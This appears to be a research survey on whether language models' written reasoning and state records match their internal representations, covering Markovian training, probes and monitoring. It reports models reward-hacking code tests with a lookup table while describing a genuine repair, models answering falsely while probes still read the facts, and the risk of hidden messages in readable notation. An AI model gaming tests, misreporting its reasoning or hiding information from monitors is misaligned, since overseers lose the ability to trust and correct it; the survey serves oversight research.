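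In one experiment, small models repaired faulty code and earned a reward for passing a few visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. After ordinary training, they almost never mentioned the table in their reasoning and often described a genuine repair instead. With the new method, they still cheated but mentioned the table much more often, so an overseer reading their reasoning would have had a better chance of catching them.

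On competition-style mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was as accurate as one with ordinary training. When the researchers added wrong hints of a kind neither model had seen in training, both models followed them at similar rates, but the model with the new training usually kept the hint visible in its reasoning. The traces were in prose, so the study doesn't show whether the method would also make a model depend more on triples or rubrics.

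### Hiding the question

The most direct remedy is to remove the question before the model answers. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had a model read a question, write a short prose trace, and then answer while seeing only the trace. They call this setup Markovian because, as in a Markov process, the next output depends only on the current state.

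Their training rewards the model for traces that make the correct answer probable:

```
reward = ln P(answer | trace) − ln P₀(answer | trace₀)
```

P₀ and trace₀ come from an untrained copy of the model, so the reward measures improvement over that copy. A separate penalty discourages the model from writing very differently from how it originally did, which makes private codes less likely. The table shows percentage scores for Llama 3.1 8B before training, after training with the question visible, and after training with it hidden.

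| Test | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |
| SVAMP, short word problems | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| Average | 19.2 | 70.2 | 66.6 |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average. Accuracy fell by 13 points on MMLU and 6 on GSM8K, and rose or fell by about a point on the other tests.

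When Viteri and colleagues deleted or replaced parts of the traces, the models that couldn't see the question usually lost more accuracy than those that could. The difference averaged 25 points on ARC-Challenge, 11 on SVAMP and about 5 on GSM8K. The design largely guarantees this, since a model that sees only the trace can't recover the missing information. Traces from Llama also helped other models predict the answers, including the much older and weaker GPT-2. This result is more informative because it means the traces probably contain ordinary, readable information and not a code that only Llama can interpret.

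Hiding the question ensures that the trace contains enough to produce the answer, but the trace may still misrepresent how the model found it. The model could work out the answer while reading the question, write it down and add a justification afterwards. Limiting the length of the trace doesn't rule this out when the answer is a single number or letter. Viteri and colleagues consider this unlikely because of the length limit and the penalty, but they don't claim that their traces are fully faithful, and they leave human studies of the traces to future work.

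The same approach could suit an explicit state. Yoneda and colleagues' robot system hides the earlier requests from the model that writes the robot's code. A developer could also have the model write the state before it learns the question. With seven people and ten swaps, it would have to record who holds what without knowing whether the question will be about the book or the lamp. It couldn't write the record to justify an answer it had already chosen, and if someone then corrected an entry, the model could no longer use the original story to override the correction. However, the model would have to record everything a question might require, and any fact it left out would be lost.

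## Comparing the written state with the model's internal representations

Hiding the question can make a model's answer depend on the state it writes down, but the network may not keep that state internally. When a model writes that the key is in the blue box, it may have worked this out while reading the story, or it may be working it out for the first time as it writes. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to tell which.

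### Reading a network and interfering with it

At each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads the list and adds to it. The numbers are unlabeled, so to find out whether the list contains the location of the key, an experimenter can train a probe, as Zhou and colleagues did to look for proof steps. The experimenter runs the model on many stories with known answers, saves the list h at a chosen token, and fits weights w so that the weighted sum w·h is high when the key is in the red box and low when it isn't. If the sum also separates the two cases in new stories, the list contains information about whether the key is in the red box.

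Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, note that probing experiments are widely used but hard to design and interpret. Easy cases can inflate the results. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, read the contents of beakers and the properties of objects in a text adventure from the internal representations of two early language models. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, report that later work found most of that accuracy came from trivial cases.

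A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. To check for this, the experimenter changes the internal activity and lets the model continue. One way is to erase the part of the list that the probe reads:

```
h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w
```

If the model then loses track of the key, it was probably using that information. This is the same idea as changing a triple in a written trace, except that the edit is inside the network.

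### Seven boxes and no running record

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists the boxes' contents, describes objects being put in, removed or moved, and ends with the start of an answer, such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers then probed CodeLlama-13B at that last word.

One set of probes tried to read the location of every object from the network. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another set tried to read only whether each object was in the box the question asked about, and was right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The probes could therefore usually read the contents of that box, but they found no full record of all seven boxes.

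Tang and colleagues also looked for earlier contents of Box 1, such as what it held before the last event. If the network worked through the events in order, these should have appeared in earlier layers than the final contents, but they didn't. The model seems to gather the relevant facts from the whole text at once, after it is clear which box matters. It does this with attention heads, the units of its attention mechanism. Some heads link each object to its box as the model processes the text, and others later use the box's number to find the object's position and copy the object from there.

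These probes can detect only information that a weighted sum picks out, so the network might keep a fuller record in a more complicated form. The result may also depend on the task. Tang and colleagues point out that small models trained on rearrangements do update a state from layer to layer. They suspect that their own models didn't have to because every event names the object it affects. "Anna and Ben swap" doesn't name an object, so a model has to know what Anna was holding to know what Ben receives. Gathering the sentences that mention the book wouldn't be enough.

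### A removal that reaches too far

When an object is removed from a box, the model marks the object's token in the sentence describing the removal, which later makes the model less likely to name that object. The mark has this effect for every box, not just the one the object came from. This caused no errors in the original test because there was only one object of each kind.

The evidence for the mark shows that probing alone can't establish which information the model uses. Researchers could use probes to detect that an object had been removed from both the object's token and the box's token, with somewhat higher accuracy at the box's token. But erasing the signal there didn't change the model's answers, whereas erasing it at the object's token made the model name the removed object again.

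If the mark applies everywhere, the model should make errors on certain new texts. Tang and colleagues tested this with three kinds of text, writing 300 of each. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the model wrongly left the object out, and the percentage of those errors that erasing the mark fixed.

| Text, shortened | CodeLlama-13B, errors | Llama-3.1-70B, errors | CodeLlama-13B, repaired | Llama-3.1-70B, repaired |
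|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84 | 49 | 66 | 59 |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56 | 27 | 73 | 74 |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

The pills example is the best evidence. In the hat example, the instruction is impossible to carry out, and a person might assume that the speaker gave the wrong box number and take the hat out of Box 3. In the peach example, the larger model made almost no errors, so its 50% repair rate comes from only a few texts. Erasing the mark also helped the smaller model less in this example, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two events right.

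### A state that exists because the model wrote it

A model that keeps triples would write "delete (pill, in, Box 0)" and leave (pill, in, Box 3) unchanged. If it answered from those triples, it would avoid the error. But the triples would then differ from the network's internal representation, which recorded only that pills were gone.

A model may write a complete list of the boxes without having a complete list internally. When it writes "Box 3:", those tokens serve as a question about Box 3, and the model can gather the facts about that box before moving on to Box 4. Seven such look-ups would produce the whole list. This is an inference from Tang and colleagues' results, since they tested single answers, not written lists. If it is right, writing the state adds computation that the network would not otherwise have done. That would help explain why writing the state often improves accuracy,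 but it would also mean that an overseer can't treat the list as a readout of a list the model already held internally.

Tang and colleagues instead propose that written steps help by keeping distances short, because signals about removals fade over a long text. But the signal that fades is the one at the box's token, and erasing it had no effect on the answers in their tests. The mark that the models use stays fairly stable.

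In August 2026, Drożdż and Heilbron reported that even small models track objects well. They wrote short, natural stories in which people move objects, and asked where one object ended up. Human readers had 40 seconds for each story, and chose the right place 79% of the time when they had two or more options. A model with 410 million parameters did about as well, counting an answer as correct if the model gave the right ending a higher probability than a wrong one. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect, even on stories where people did much worse.

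The two studies don't contradict each other, because Drożdż and Heilbron measured only answers. A model that gathers facts at the end can give the same answers as one that keeps a running record. Drożdż and Heilbron also used stories in which no objects were removed, and they asked where an object was, not what a place contained. A model might answer that kind of question by finding the object's last move.

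Their results do show a difference between tracking a situation and reporting it. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores by up to 52 points when they had to state the location themselves, but didn't make them better at telling a correct ending from a wrong one. A model that writes a poor state may therefore still have been able to identify the right one.

### Reading facts that the model hasn't written

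A researcher can try to read triples from a model's activations instead of asking the model to write them. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) did this with Tulu-2-13B, a model based on Llama 2. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method should return WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

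Ordinary probes can detect names, countries, jobs and foods at individual tokens. The harder problem is to find out who has which job. Earlier work had found that the activity at a token contains one part for the word and another for what it belongs with:

```
activity at "Greg"    = part for Greg    + binding part 1
activity at "nurse"   = part for nurse   + binding part 1
activity at "Laura"   = part for Laura   + binding part 2
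```

In the model, the binding parts for a name and its job are similar, by a measure the researchers worked out, rather than identical as in this sketch. The method assigns each job to the name with the most similar binding part. When the researchers swapped the binding parts of two names, the model also swapped its answers about those people, so it does use this information.

Each test text gave a country, a job and a food for each of two people, six facts in all. The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on template sentences, short stories with the same facts, and Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model questions about each text. The table shows the percentage of texts with all six facts right and, in brackets, the average overlap with the correct set. Five correct facts and one wrong one would give an overlap of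 5/7, or 71%.

| Text | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100 (100) | 97 (99) |
| Stories | 93 (98) | 55 (90) |
| Spanish stories | 40 (78) | 26 (78) |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 7 (49) | 98 (99) |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 4 (48) | 55 (90) |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 6 (51) | 24 (76) |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer them wrongly | 0 (0) | 9 (68) |

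The probes did about as well when the model was following an instruction to answer wrongly as when it answered normally. The model had evidently represented who lived where and then answered differently. After the researchers trained it to give wrong answers in Spanish, the probes recovered fewer facts, but the model's own answers matched none of the facts. In a third test, the model tended to guess people's genders from stereotypes about their jobs, even when the text stated their genders. The probes showed less of this bias, but still some, so stereotypes had affected how the model linked the facts as well as how it answered.

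This is useful to an overseer because the probe produces the notation, so the model can read and answer in ordinary prose without losing accuracy to a required format. An instruction to lie in the answer also doesn't automatically change the facts that the probe finds. However, the probe got at least one fact wrong or missed one in nearly half of the stories, which is a high error rate for a monitor that has to notice a single false statement.

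The method also works only in a very small world. Each category has between 14 and 60 possible values, and the category alone determines the relation. Any country paired with Greg becomes LivesIn(Greg, country), so the probe couldn't distinguish living in Peru from being born there or refusing to go there. With three people, the similarity measure no longer clearly separated the second from the third. The texts also contained no events. If Tang and colleagues are right, a network may have no complete current state to read after a series of events. A program could perhaps read each event from the activations and keep the state up to date, but neither study tried this.

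### Which contents a model can put into words

Propositional probes test for facts that a researcher has chosen in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a more open-ended method, the *Jacobian lens*, and applies it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later.

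```
J = average of  ∂(numbers in the final layer, at this or a later token)
                / ∂(numbers in the layer under study)
```

The matrix of derivatives J measures how much a small change in one layer's activity alters the last layer's, averaged over a thousand texts. Multiplying the earlier layer's activity by J and then applying the model's own final step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are a rough list of what the model is ready to produce text about.

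When Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider", although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 such prompts.

These patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and much of what the model does seems not to depend on them. When asked the language of a Spanish passage, the model normally answered Spanish. After the pattern for Spanish was swapped for the one for French, it answered French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model wrapped lines of text at the right width while the lens detected no numbers. When the model was asked for the width, the lens did detect the number,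 and swapping it changed the model's reply from 46 to 65 but had no effect on where it wrapped the lines.

A model can therefore write down a fact correctly while its behaviour depends on another representation of that fact. If a model had to maintain a field such as "line width: 46", the field could be accurate, yet editing it might not change where the model breaks lines.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that intermediate results can appear in order. As Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. So networks can work step by step when each step needs the previous result, even though CodeLlama didn't do so with the boxes. When the researchers suppressed the patterns that the lens detects, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They take this to mean that the written steps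 store results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

However, the lens can't produce triples. A list containing "key", "red" and "blue" doesn't show which box the key is in, and a concept whose name takes several tokens may appear in pieces or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass these patterns, so monitoring them wouldn't be enough. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because they can't inspect its activations, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

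### When a symbol changes its meaning

Even if a written state corresponds to an internal one, the model may use the symbols differently from how a reader understands them. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more optimistically that the part of an advanced AI that represents the world would probably consist of consistently formatted pieces that match concepts people recognise. A participant in the discussion of the post suggested building a system whose world model has to be an explicit mixture of ordinary language, equations and code. Another replied that if such a system worked well, its wording and concepts would drift away from human ones, and that forcing the text to look readable would leave room for hidden messages.

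Drift could happen, for example, if a robot is trained to record blocks as clean or dirty but is rewarded only for handling them correctly. The robot avoids stacking anything on dirty blocks. If it also drops fewer fragile blocks when it labels them "dirty", training will reinforce that label. The robot performs better and the record keeps its format, but a person reading the record will wrongly think the fragile blocks are dirty.

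A fixed vocabulary prevents a model from inventing symbols, as models do when they design their own shorthand, but it doesn't stop a model from using an existing symbol with a new meaning. A solver keeps the meanings of "and", "not" and "for every" fixed because it always treats them the same way, but it treats a predicate such as Dirty as just a name. If a model consistently wrote "red" for blue and "blue" for red, every rule about boxes would still hold and every consistency check would still pass.

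Comparing the notation with an outside source, such as a camera, a simulator or a person who knows where the key is, would catch this. That works well for physical objects such as boxes and blocks. It is much harder for entries such as "user's goal" or "risk: low", because no instrument can measure the right value. Those are also the entries where an overseer would most like to know what the model means.

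There is little direct evidence on how often fixed notations drift. Other models could use the traces that Viteri and colleagues trained Llama to write, which is some evidence against drift, but those traces were in prose and the training penalised unusual text. Tang and colleagues' removal mark shows that a mismatch can occur without any such training. CodeLlama often responded to "Remove the pill from Box 0" as if it concerned every pill, although a reader would take it to mean one pill in one box. Researchers could test for drift by training a model on a fixed notation and checking, at several points in the training, whether each symbol still matched the simulated world and whether the same probes still worked.
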